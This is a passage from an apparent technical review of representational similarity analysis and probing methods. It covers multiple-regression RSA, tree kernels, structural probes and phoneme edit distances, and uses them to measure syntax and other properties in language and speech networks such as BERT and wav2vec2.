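Here e_C is the sum of squared errors when C alone predicts D, and e_C+H is the sum when C and H predict D together. With one hypothesis matrix, the coefficient is the square of the partial correlation. *Analyzing analytical methods* used this coefficient to check that a speech network's apparent sensitivity to phonemes was not due to similarities between the pictures that the speech described. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex for generalizing the structure of problems*, a study of recorded neurons, fitted nine matrices together and calculated the coefficient for each by leaving that matrix out of the full regression.

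Neither measure shows how prominent a property is. In the four-word example, the coefficient is 1 both for number given animacy and for animacy given number, because the two matrices together predict the distances perfectly. But adding number to a regression on animacy reduces the squared error by only 1, while adding animacy to a regression on number reduces it by 81, out of a total variation of 97.33. Researchers interested in prominence should therefore report these reductions in error or the regression weights.

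### Regressing the distances on several matrices

In multiple-regression RSA, the researcher predicts the network's distances from several hypothesis matrices at once:

Dᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁H₁,ᵢⱼ + β₂H₂,ᵢⱼ + … + error

The weight β₁ shows how much the predicted distance grows when H₁ increases by one and the other matrices stay the same. The table includes the letter-counting layer for comparison.

| Pair | Animacy | Number | Four-word layer | Letter-counting layer |
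|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hammer, hammers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat, hammer | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| cats, hammers | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| cat, hammers | 1 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| cats, hammer | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

In the four-word layer, pairs that differ only in number are at distance 1, pairs that differ only in animacy are at distance 9, and pairs that differ in both are at distance 10. A regression with a constant of 0 and weights of 9 for animacy and 1 for number therefore reproduces all six distances. It detects the number distinction, which the RSA score of −0.41 did not show, and recovers the relative sizes of the two differences.

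This works because squared Euclidean distances add up over perpendicular directions. Kriegeskorte (2015) gives the derivation in a workshop talk. If a layer represents feature k of input i by the activation wₖfₖ(i), with one unit per feature, then

dᵢⱼ² = Σ [wₖfₖ(i) − wₖfₖ(j)]² = Σ wₖ² [fₖ(i) − fₖ(j)]²

So the matrix of squared distances is a weighted sum of single-feature matrices, with weights wₖ². Animals and tools are three units apart, and singulars and plurals are one unit apart, so the weights are 9 and 1. Because a square can't be negative, Kriegeskorte fits the weights by non-negative least squares, which finds the best-fitting weights that are zero or higher.

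In a real network, a feature usually corresponds to a direction across many units. If the directions for two features are not perpendicular, pairs that differ in both get an extra term, which is positive for some pairs and negative for others. In a balanced crossed design, these terms cancel out and leave the regression weights unchanged, though they increase the error.

Several studies use this approach with more matrices. *The representational space of observed actions* uses ten matrices to explain brain responses to pictures of actions, and measures dissimilarity with squared Euclidean distance because squared distances add linearly. *Metric Learning Encoding Models* (2024) combines the feature distances for each pair of inputs in a weighted norm, and learns the weights that make this norm best approximate the distances between a language model's embeddings.

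The similarity of the raw inputs can also serve as a confound matrix. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) regressed it out before comparing networks. One test used 20 images and the first layer of ResNets, a common type of image network. Before the correction, CKA was 0.99 between two networks with heavy random noise added to their weights, but only 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it retrained on other images. After the correction, CKA was 0.43 for the noisy pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

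Cui and colleagues also tested whether RSA could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the second of eight blocks of layers, ordinary RSA identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how the random networks were made, while the corrected version identified all of them. In the last five blocks, neither version identified any. So the correction helps mainly in early layers, where activations still closely follow the input. The regression in hypothesis-driven RSA can include the input distances as another matrix, alongside the untrained baseline.

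### When the regression fails

The regression can only adjust for confounds that the researcher includes. In the letter-counting layer, the pairs that differ in both animacy and number are at distances 16 and 4, which average 10. Least squares therefore returns the same weights as before, 9 for animacy and 1 for number, although the unit only counts letters. The only sign of the missing confound is that the two matrices now explain 57% of the variation in the distances instead of all of it, which nobody would notice in real data, where the fit is never close to perfect.

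Adding a matrix of squared differences in letter count corrects the weights to 1 for letters and 0 for animacy and number. Even so, a layer that represented animacy and number along a single direction, with three steps for one and one step for the other, would produce the same distances. To tell these layers apart, the researcher needs words such as *elephant* and *saw*. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that fully removes confounds from natural images, because the researcher does not know all of them. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* likewise calls for experiments that manipulate the images.

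A matrix that puts the pairs in the right order but spaces them wrongly also causes errors. Suppose the researcher controls for letter count with plain differences (1, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 2) instead of squared ones. The two versions rank the pairs identically, so their rank correlation is 1. But the regression on the letter-counting layer now gives weights of 6 for letters, −3 for animacy and 1 for number, when the last two should be 0. These weights, with a constant of −6, fit all six distances perfectly. With squared Euclidean distances, a numerical property that the layer encodes linearly should therefore enter as squared differences. For a property with two values, coded 0 and 1, squaring makes no difference.

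Other distance measures do not add in the same way. If we add 3 to the first unit's activation for every word in the original four-word layer, the squared Euclidean distances stay the same, but the cosine distances change because the animal vectors are now much longer than the tool vectors. A regression on the cosine distances gives number a weight of 0.07 and animacy a weight of −0.02, so the more prominent property gets a weight with the wrong sign. Subtracting each unit's mean first would undo this shift, but it doesn't guarantee that cosine or correlation distances add.

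Ranking the distances discards how much they differ. The ranks of the six original distances are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5, and regressing them on the two matrices gives weights of 4 for animacy and 2 for number. These weights would be the same if the second unit's activations were a thousand times smaller. Partial rank correlations have a related weakness, because they adjust for a linear relationship between ranks, and the network's distances may combine the properties in another way.

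The derivation above allows only positive weights. Noise can produce a negative one, but a clearly negative weight suggests a missing matrix, the wrong spacing or an unsuitable distance. Non-negative least squares hides negative weights, so the unconstrained regression is worth running as well.

Nearly identical matrices make the weights unreliable even if the model is otherwise correct. *The representational space of observed actions* checked for this with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − Rᵢ²), where Rᵢ² is the share of the variation in matrix i that the other matrices predict. The factor is 1.33 for animacy and number in the four-word example. If concreteness and imageability ratings were both normally distributed, the absolute differences between words on the two ratings would correlate at about 0.84. The factor would then be about 3.4, meaning that each estimated weight would have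 about 3.4 times the variance it would have if the two matrices were uncorrelated.

Iaia and colleagues also removed properties from the embeddings by predicting each embedding from the property and subtracting the prediction. Removing concreteness lowered the correlation between the models' distances and people's similarity judgements by 20.6% on average. Removing imageability also changed the correlation significantly in four of the five models, but by less. The comparison gives some support to concreteness, but the two properties are so similar that it can't rule out a contribution from imageability.

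Multiple-regression RSA also gives up part of RSA's advantage over probes, because it fits one weight per matrix and a constant. A probe fits far more parameters, but with many matrices and few inputs, the researcher should still test the weights on new inputs. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* found that a better fit does not necessarily identify the right hypothesis. In simulations where the correct model was known, fitting weights to the features improved predictions on held-out data for both the correct model and its rival, but did not consistently make it easier to tell which was correct.

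Testing the weights for significance is harder still. Guillot and Rousset showed that the partial Mantel test, which shuffles labels to test a partial correlation, produces nearly as many excess false positives as the simple test when both variables vary smoothly across a map. In a simulation based on real sites in Cameroon, the partial test's error rate was 27.5% instead of 5%. Quilodrán and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, note that critics also fault Mantel-type tests for low statistical power.

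## Structured targets: syntax trees and phoneme strings

A linear probe computes one weighted sum for each value of a property, which works for a dozen parts of speech but not for syntax trees. A 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion possible trees in which every phrase has two parts, so a probe would never have seen most of the trees in its test set. A researcher could train a parser on the activation vectors instead, but Chrupała and Alishahi warned in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (2019) that the analysis might then be no simpler than the network it was meant to explain. They used RSA, which needs only a number for how similar two trees are and doesn't have to predict a tree. This was the original argument for hypothesis-driven RSA in language research, and it holds even if probes are perfectly reliable.

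### Measuring the similarity of two trees

Chrupała and Alishahi used the tree kernel, which Collins and Duffy developed for parsing (*Convolution Kernels for Natural Language*, 2001). It counts the fragments that two trees share. Each branching in a tree follows a rule, such as S → NP V, which divides a sentence (S) into a noun phrase (NP) and a verb (V). A fragment is any connected part of a tree that consists of complete rules.

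Take the sentences *The dog sleeps* and *Mary sleeps*. Chrupała and Alishahi replaced every English word with a placeholder, X, so that shared words would not count as shared structure. With D for determiner and N for noun, the rules are:

- *The dog sleeps*: S → NP V, NP → D N, D → X, N → X, V → X
- *Mary sleeps*: S → NP V, NP → N, N → X, V → X

The trees share four fragments: N → X, V → X, S → NP V, and S → NP V combined with V → X. The two noun phrases expand by different rules, so no shared fragment includes either expansion.

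Listing fragments is impractical for longer sentences, so the kernel counts them recursively. For a node n₁ in one tree and a node n₂ in the other, C(n₁, n₂) is

- 0 if the rules at the two nodes differ,
- λ if the rules are the same and both nodes are directly above a word,
- λ × (1 + C(first children)) × (1 + C(second children)) × … if the rules are the same and the nodes are higher up.

In each bracket, the 1 covers fragments that stop at that child, and C covers those that continue below it. The kernel K(T₁, T₂) is the sum of C over all pairs of nodes.

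The discount parameter λ reduces the weight of large fragments. A fragment with m rules contributes λᵐ, so the kernel for the two example sentences is 3λ + λ². With λ = 1, the kernel is the number of shared fragments.

Large trees contain more fragments and therefore have larger kernels. To correct for this, Chrupała and Alishahi normalised the kernel:

K′(T₁, T₂) = K(T₁, T₂) / √( K(T₁, T₁) · K(T₂, T₂) )

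This gives 1 for identical trees and 0 for trees with nothing in common. The distance in the hypothesis matrix is 1 − K′.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *The dog sleeps* with itself | 17 | 4.22 |
| *Mary sleeps* with itself | 10 | 3.06 |
| The two sentences together | 4 | 1.75 |
| Normalised kernel | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Distance | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The discount has a much larger effect on long sentences. A 16-word tree in which every phrase splits in half contains about 460,000 fragments, and all but 1,500 of them include the rule at the top. If two such trees differ only in that rule, and no rule occurs twice within a tree, their normalised kernel is 0.003 with no discount (λ = 1) and 0.65 with λ = 0.5. The value of λ is therefore part of the hypothesis, because it determines how much a single difference at the top of a tree reduces the similarity.

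### Encoders for arithmetic

Chrupała and Alishahi first tested the method on a language they had designed, where they knew what a network had to compute. Its expressions use addition and subtraction modulo 10, so ((6+2)−(3+7)) evaluates to 8 − 0 = 8.

They trained three encoders with the same architecture, an LSTM, which reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. The final state, a list of 128 numbers, was the expression's activation vector. The first encoder learned to output the value of the expression, and the second learned to output the depth of its tree. The third, called infix-to-prefix, learned to rewrite the expression with each operator in front, as in (−(+62)(+37)), a task that requires the whole structure. An encoder with random weights was the untrained baseline.

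On 2,000 new expressions, they used regression probes to predict value and depth, and computed RSA scores for value, depth and the tree kernel. They also introduced RSA-regress, a fitted variant of RSA:

1. Draw 200 further expressions to serve as anchors.
2. For each test expression, list its 200 similarities to the anchors in the network and its 200 similarities to them according to the hypothesis.
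3. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the second list from the first.
4. Correlate the predictions with the true values on expressions left out of the fit.

RSA-regress is in effect a probe with 200 inputs, 200 outputs and 40,200 fitted parameters. It can handle trees because it only needs similarities between them, but like a probe it can also find properties that are not prominent in the representation.

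In the layer from the earlier examples, the RSA score for grammatical number across *cat*, *cats*, *hammer* and *hammers* is −0.41. With *cat* and *cats* as anchors, subtracting each word's squared distance to *cats* from its squared distance to *cat* gives 9 − 10 = −1 for *hammer* and 10 − 9 = 1 for *hammers*. The large animacy difference is the same for both anchors, so it cancels out, and a regression can recover number exactly.

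The scores for value and depth, all of them correlations, were as follows.

| Encoder | Value: probe | Value: RSA | Value: RSA-regress | Depth: probe | Depth: RSA | Depth: RSA-regress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Value | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Depth | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Infix-to-prefix | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

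All three methods gave their highest scores where an encoder's training task matched the tested property. They differed on depth in the encoder trained on value, where the probe scored 0.70 but RSA scored only 0.05. The probe could recover depth from that encoder's representations, but depth hardly affected the distances between them. Both scores were higher in the untrained encoder. An encoder has to keep track of the brackets to compute the value, but its final state only needs to contain the result.

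For the tree kernel there are no probe scores, because a tree is not a label.

| Encoder | RSA, λ = 1 | RSA, λ = 0.5 | RSA-regress, λ = 1 | RSA-regress, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Value | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Depth | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Infix-to-prefix | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

The infix-to-prefix encoder scored highest by both RSA and RSA-regress, as Chrupała and Alishahi had expected. With λ = 0.5, the depth encoder scored 0.87 by RSA-regress but −0.06 by RSA. A regression could predict much of the tree structure from the depth encoder's activations, but the distances between those activations did not follow that structure.

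### Why subtracting the baseline can mislead

Researchers usually measure the effect of training by subtracting the untrained model's score from the trained model's. For the infix-to-prefix encoder with λ = 0.5, the difference in RSA scores is 0.53 − (−0.33) = 0.86. Chrupała and Alishahi consider this a better estimate than 0.53 alone because the correlation was negative before training.

For RSA-regress, the same subtraction gives 0.96 − 0.63 = 0.33, which they call misleading. A regression can turn a negative relationship into a positive score. If a single network similarity correlates at −0.33 with the kernel, the regression gives it a negative weight, and the predictions correlate at +0.33 with the true values. Training could completely reverse the arrangement of the expressions without changing this score. The scores of 0.63 and 0.96 may come from different patterns in the activations,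 and if so, their difference does not measure how much training changed the encoder.

Ordinary regression probes have the same problem. The untrained baseline still shows how well the method can score on an untrained network, so it helps guard against overinterpreting a high score. Chrupała and Alishahi recommend reporting plain RSA alongside RSA-regress, because the sign of the plain RSA score shows the direction of the relationship.

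Chrupała and Alishahi also plotted the distances to find out why the untrained score was negative. They attribute the negative correlation to most pairs of expressions being far apart according to the kernel but close together in the untrained encoder. This can't fully explain it, because a Pearson correlation does not depend on the overall level of either set of distances. Pairs with more similar trees must also have tended to be further apart in the encoder, and the plot does not show why.

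### English sentences

Chrupała and Alishahi then analysed 2,002 English sentences from weblogs, emails, reviews and similar texts, with 200 more as anchors. They tested BERT, one of the newest language models at the time, and Infersent, an LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For BERT, they used the vector of a marker placed at the start of every sentence. As a baseline without word order, they used a bag of words, which lists how often each word occurs. "Best" means the BERT layer with the highest score on each measure.

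| Representation | RSA, λ = 0.5 | RSA, λ = 1 | RSA-regress, λ = 0.5 | RSA-regress, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Infersent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Infersent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BERT last layer, untrained | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| BERT last layer, trained | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| BERT best layer, untrained | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
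| BERT best layer, trained | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With λ = 0.5, BERT's best layer scored 0.32 after training and 0.14 before. But the bag of words scored 0.18, although it contains no word order and therefore no tree. This is probably because a sentence's words correlate with its structure. For example, *because* usually introduces a clause, and long sentences have both more words and larger trees.

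The stricter kernel (λ = 1) gave lower RSA scores but separated the representations better. The bag of words and the untrained networks scored zero or less, while all the trained networks scored above zero. RSA-regress did not show this contrast, since even the bag of words scored 0.40.

BERT's scores peaked between layers 15 and 22 of 24, depending on the measure, and then declined. In the last layer, training increased the RSA score for λ = 0.5 by only 0.04, so a researcher who looked only at that layer would have found little effect of training on how BERT encodes syntax.

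### Learning the distances inside a sentence

The kernel compares whole sentences, whereas *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) compares the words within a sentence. It uses dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, *chef* is one link away from *was*, while *store* is four links away, even though it is right next to *was* in the sentence.

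The distances between words in a syntax tree determine the whole tree except the direction of its links, because words at distance 1 are directly linked. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that even the order of the distances is enough to recover the tree. A hypothesis matrix of tree distances could therefore test for a complete tree without a classifier.

Hewitt did not expect the raw distances between word vectors to match this matrix, since the vectors have to carry much more than syntax. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix B that transforms the vectors before measuring the distance:

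d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training minimises the absolute difference between this squared distance and the tree distance, averaged over the word pairs in each sentence. For a layer of 1,024 units, B has up to 1,048,576 entries.

Squared distance worked better in practice than plain distance, perhaps for a geometric reason. If every link in the tree has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, two words that are k links apart have a squared distance of exactly k. Plain distance can't reproduce every tree. For example, if three words all depend on a fourth, each would have to be at distance 1 from the fourth and distance 2 from the other two, so every pair would have to lie on opposite sides of the fourth word, which is impossible for three points.

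Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by choosing the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance. They trained and tested the probe on the Penn Treebank.

| Representation | Links correct (%) | Rank correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
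| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

Hewitt and Manning conclude that the probe can't learn to parse from just any informative vectors, because on vectors without context it did worse than a baseline that links each word to the next. However, it got nearly 60% of the links right on an untrained layer, so the effect of the network's training is the improvement beyond that. They also found that restricting B to 64 or 128 output dimensions did not reduce accuracy, so the probe needs only a small part of the activation space.

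Researchers dispute how flexible the structural probe should be, as they do for other probes. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared it with a conventional parser that had equally few parameters, and the parser got more links right in seven of nine languages. Hewitt and Manning had accepted that other probes might parse better, but they wanted to test the stricter claim that a single distance, defined for the whole layer, reproduces the tree. A better fit may also require a non-linear transformation. Lee and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a non-linear structural probe recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

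Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, compared the structural probe with the raw distances between activation vectors, which require no fitting. They used layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, and also tested the Polar Probe, an extension that predicts the direction and type of each link. On ordinary text, both probes found far more correct links than the raw distances did, so much of the syntax these probes recover is not visible in those distances.

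The probes' advantage over raw distances varied across links. The two were about equally accurate for words ten levels deep in the tree, and for the innermost subject and verb in sentences such as "The cat that the fox chases moves", where *fox* and *chases* are adjacent. When Diego-Simón and colleagues put adverbs between subject and verb, a distance of three words was enough to reduce the probes' accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

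In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. It made more mistakes when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. Word predictability made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that part of the problem comes from the training data, in which most links are between adjacent words. If so, fitting the probe can add a bias that the network's own distances don't have. They also say the language models may encode syntax non-linearly or imperfectly.

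### From no fitting to full fitting

Between RSA and the structural probe lies feature-reweighted RSA. Kaniuth and Hebart (2022), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, object that classical RSA treats every feature as equally important. In their method, each unit k gets a weight wₖ of zero or more:

dᵢⱼ² = Σ wₖ (hᵢₖ − hⱼₖ)²

A regression fits the weights so that the network's distances match the target distances as closely as possible. This is the structural probe with a diagonal matrix B whose diagonal entries are √wₖ.

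In the four-word layer, giving the first unit a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1 reproduces the number matrix exactly, so the score for number rises from −0.41 to 1. The reweighted score shows only that some weighting of the units makes number prominent, not whether number is prominent without reweighting.

The result also depends on how the information is spread over the units. If we rotate the four points by 45 degrees, each unit carries equal parts of animacy and number. Pairs that differ only in animacy then have nine times the squared distance of pairs that differ only in number, however we weight the units. The structural probe can still isolate number, because B can subtract one unit from the other. Plain RSA with Euclidean distances gives the same score before and after the rotation.

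For a layer with 1,024 units, the methods fit the following numbers of parameters.

| Method | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|
| RSA | 0 |
| Multiple-regression RSA | One per hypothesis matrix, plus a constant |
| Feature-reweighted RSA | 1,024 |
| RSA-regress with 200 anchors | 40,200 |
| Structural probe | Up to 1,048,576 |

These numbers are only a rough guide because penalties on large weights reduce a method's flexibility. But each step down the table makes it easier to find a property that accounts for little of the variance, and makes the score a poorer guide to the property's prominence. Multiple-regression RSA can separate known confounds, but its weights can be misleading if an important matrix is missing. Feature-reweighted RSA can ignore irrelevant units but can overfit. RSA-regress can find weak relationships for any target with a similarity measure, but it does not show their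 direction. The structural probe can use any direction in activation space and produces a transformation that researchers can study further, but it can learn the biases of its training sentences.

More fitting doesn't guarantee a better match on new inputs. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) reweighted 16 sets of image features to bring their distances closer to those between brain responses. About a thousand training pairs were too few to give each of several thousand dimensions its own weight, so the study first reduced every set to 40 dimensions. The reweighted features had a correlation of 0.092 with the brain distances, compared with 0.175 for the same 40 dimensions without weights. Reweighting helped in only one of the 16 cases. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* likewise found no consistent improvement from reweighting in simulations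 of brain data with a sample size of 100 and heavy noise, though reweighting generally helped when there was less noise.

### Comparing phoneme strings

Speech has structured targets too. An utterance is a string of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and two strings can differ in length and order as well as in the sounds themselves. The usual measure is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i phonemes of one string and the first j of the other, then

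D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

where c is 0 if phonemes i and j are the same and 1 otherwise. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The starting values are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j.

Chrupała and Alishahi used this measure in *Analyzing analytical methods*, a 2020 study with Bertrand Higy. To correct for length, they defined the similarity of two strings a and b as

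sim(a, b) = 1 − Levenshtein(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

where |a| is the number of phonemes in a. *Cat* and *scat* differ by one insertion and the longer word has four phonemes, so their similarity is 0.75. *Cat* and *tack* contain the same three phonemes in reverse order. They differ by two substitutions, and their similarity is 0.33.

### Single frames and whole utterances

The study compared probes with RSA on three speech networks. The first was a transformer trained for speech recognition, with a word error rate of 2.6% on clean recordings. The second was a recurrent network trained to match spoken captions with pictures. The third had nearly the same architecture as the second but was trained to recognise speech, which made it easier to separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture. The study also included an untrained version of each network.

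For each network, the study analysed both single frames, which last a few milliseconds, and whole utterances. For frames, a probe predicted the phoneme, while the hypothesis matrix for RSA recorded whether two frames had the same phoneme. Each frame appeared in only one pair to avoid dependence between the distances. For utterances, the study pooled the frames' vectors using either a simple average or one with learned weights. A probe then predicted whether each phoneme occurred in the utterance, and RSA compared the pooled vectors with the phoneme strings. The probe's labels would be the same for *cat* and *tack*, so only RSA tested the order of the sounds here.

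At the utterance level, both methods clearly separated trained from untrained networks. In the recurrent networks, the trained and untrained scores diverged from the early recurrent layers onwards. At the frame level, RSA correlations were low throughout and barely separated trained from untrained versions of any network. The frame-level probe separated them well in the transformer but only weakly in the recurrent networks. Learned pooling gave more erratic results than a simple average because its weights are hard to train.

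The suspected cause of the weak frame-level RSA scores is the imbalance of the labels, which lowers the correlation with a category matrix, as in the earlier example of ten word classes. If a language has 40 equally common phonemes, only one random pair in 40 matches. The correlation between a yes-or-no variable and a continuous one, called the point-biserial correlation, is then

r = δ√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + δ²p(1 − p))

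Here p is the share of matching pairs, and δ is the difference between the mean distances of mismatched and matched pairs, measured in standard deviations of the distances within either group. Suppose δ is 1 in a trained network and 0.5 in an untrained one. With equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs, the scores are 0.45 and 0.24. If only one pair in 40 matches, they are 0.15 and 0.08, although the layers are the same. The imbalance therefore also narrows the gap between the scores of trained and untrained networks.

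The study offers this only as a possible explanation. A frame's activation vector may also depend more on the speaker, the pitch and the neighbouring sounds than on the phoneme, in which case a low score would be correct. Researchers could test this by sampling equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs. They could also use a graded matrix, in which similar sounds such as *p* and *b* are closer than *p* and *a*. String similarities are already graded, which may be one reason RSA worked better on whole utterances.

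The study treats a clear difference between trained and untrained networks as a sign of a good method, but this criterion needs some care. In an untrained recurrent network, each state mixes the current sound with previous ones, which may make phonemes easier to read. If so, the small gap in the frame-level probe's scores is a real result rather than a failure of the probe. When the study averaged an untrained network's states over an utterance, they largely cancelled out and left vectors close to zero. Some of the large gap at the utterance level therefore comes from averaging rather than learning.

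If the researchers had used only the frame-level probe, they would have concluded that training had little effect on how the recurrent networks encode phonemes. They therefore recommend always testing untrained networks, using more than one method, and adding utterance-level analyses to frame-level ones.

### Syntax in speech networks

Shen, Alishahi and colleagues (2023) later applied the tree kernel to speech networks in *Wave to Syntax*. They tested several networks based on wav2vec2, which learns from unlabelled recordings, and a similar network, HuBERT, on about 24,600 audiobook utterances and 27,500 spoken picture captions. A ridge probe predicted the depth of each utterance's syntax tree, and RSA-regress predicted the utterance's similarity to 200 anchor sentences under the tree kernel (λ = 0.5).

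Both methods found the most syntax in the middle layers. Scores dropped in the last layers of networks trained to reconstruct or identify missing parts of the audio, but not in one trained only to match speech with pictures. Further training on speech recognition raised the scores. A large version of wav2vec2 with this training had the highest tree-kernel score of the speech networks, close to BERT's scores. But a bag of words also did well, and Shen and colleagues concluded that most of the syntactic information in the speech networks was tied to word choice.

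In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) return to this question with an "encoding probe", which measures prominence by predicting the activations from a set of known features. They then remove one group of features, refit the regression, and use the increase in unexplained variance to measure how much that group contributes beyond the others.

In wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phoneme with 70.3%, each in its best layer and averaged over classes, but phonetic features contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did. In a version trained to identify speakers, a probe could still identify phonemes from the top layers to some extent, although phonetic features accounted for a negligible share of the variance there. The arithmetic encoders showed the same mismatch between how well a probe can decode a property and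 how much that property contributes to the activations, but wav2vec2 was trained on real speech.

For both BERT and wav2vec2, removing the syntactic features left more variance unexplained, even with word vectors still in the regression. The effect was larger in BERT, and word vectors contributed more than syntax in every network. Shen and colleagues conclude that the networks encode some syntax beyond the choice of words. The evidence is not conclusive, because their syntactic features included each word's position and the length of the utterance, so a network that encoded only position could appear to encode syntax. They also warn that larger and richer feature sets tend to contribute more, which makes comparisons between feature sets uncertain.

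The encoding probe is an alternative to RSA for measuring prominence. Shen and colleagues argue that RSA does not compare the contributions of several features or control for correlations between them. This is true of a single RSA score, but multiple-regression RSA does both. The encoding probe needs each target as a list of numbers. For syntax, its inputs were parts of speech, dependency types, depths, positions and lengths, which do not specify the tree. A tree kernel or a matrix of tree distances can represent the structure without such a list.

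## Context words and word classes in language models

In their work on syntax, Chrupała and Alishahi compared several networks with one hypothesis, the tree kernel, whereas Lepori and McCoy tested several rival hypotheses on a single network, BERT. BERT's vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence, so *charged* gets one vector when a bull charges someone and another when a prosecutor does. Lepori and McCoy asked which of the surrounding words the vector reflects most.

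### Hypotheses built from word vectors

The main experiment used the verbs *is* and *are*. A small artificial grammar generated 2,000 sentences like "The doctors by the cars are ugly", with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, and 2,000 with a relative clause in the same place. Removing duplicates and sentences that used one noun twice left 1,863 and 1,869. In both kinds, the noun closer to the verb is not its subject, so a network that linked each verb to the nearest noun would pick the wrong noun.

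Lepori and McCoy built the hypotheses from GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of 300 numbers learned from which words occur together in text. For the subject hypothesis, they joined the vectors of the verb and its subject end to end, giving 600 numbers per sentence, and filled the hypothesis matrix with the distances between these joined vectors. The rival hypothesis uses the other noun in the sentence (the non-argument noun) instead of the subject, and the null hypothesis uses a random noun that does not appear in the sentence. BERT's matrix contains the distances between its last-layer vectors for the verb, which have 768 numbers each. The distance between two vectors is one minus their Spearman correlation, and the RSA score is the Spearman correlation between BERT's matrix and a hypothesis matrix.

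Word vectors provide graded distances without anyone having to choose them. A sentence about doctors is closer to one about lawyers than to one about cars, whereas a category matrix would need a list of noun classes. Including the verb in every hypothesis controls for its identity, since BERT's vectors for *is* and *are* probably differ greatly regardless of the subject.

However, such a matrix combines two predictions, that the verb's vector reflects the subject and that it arranges subjects the way GloVe does. If the second is wrong, the score can be low even when the vector does reflect the subject. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) found that older word vectors fit current models only loosely. They compared the similarities among 5,000 nouns in eight language models with those in several reference sets. The average correlation was 0.20 for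 FastText, a set of fixed word vectors like GloVe, and 0.11 for BERT, but 0.74 for the average of the other seven models. The FastText correlation was 0.15 when they obtained the models' vectors by averaging each noun over 50 ordinary sentences, and 0.21 when they placed the noun in a prompt that asked about it.

A poor fit between GloVe and BERT would lower all of Lepori and McCoy's scores, but it should not bias them toward the subject over the other noun, because the same nouns fill both positions.

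### Subjects and antecedents

A second experiment applied the method to pronouns. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", *himself* refers to the politician, but *him* in its place would refer to the person. The antecedent, the noun the pronoun refers to, is the nearer one in the first case and the more distant one in the second, so a preference for either position could not produce the right answer in both. The table gives the scores, with "linked noun" meaning the subject or the antecedent.

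| BERT vector | Linked noun | Other noun | Absent noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, after a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| Verb, after a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| *himself* and similar pronouns | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| *him* and similar pronouns | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

In every row, BERT's vectors reflect the linked noun most, the other noun in the sentence less, and a noun absent from the sentence least.

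Lepori and McCoy tested each difference with a sign test, which counts the samples in which one hypothesis scores higher than the other. They used 100 overlapping samples of 200 sentences each. If neither hypothesis were better, each would score higher in about 50 samples. A count of 67 or more gives a p-value below 0.001. The test ignores the size of the differences, so it treats a gap of 0.046 the same as one of 0.011.

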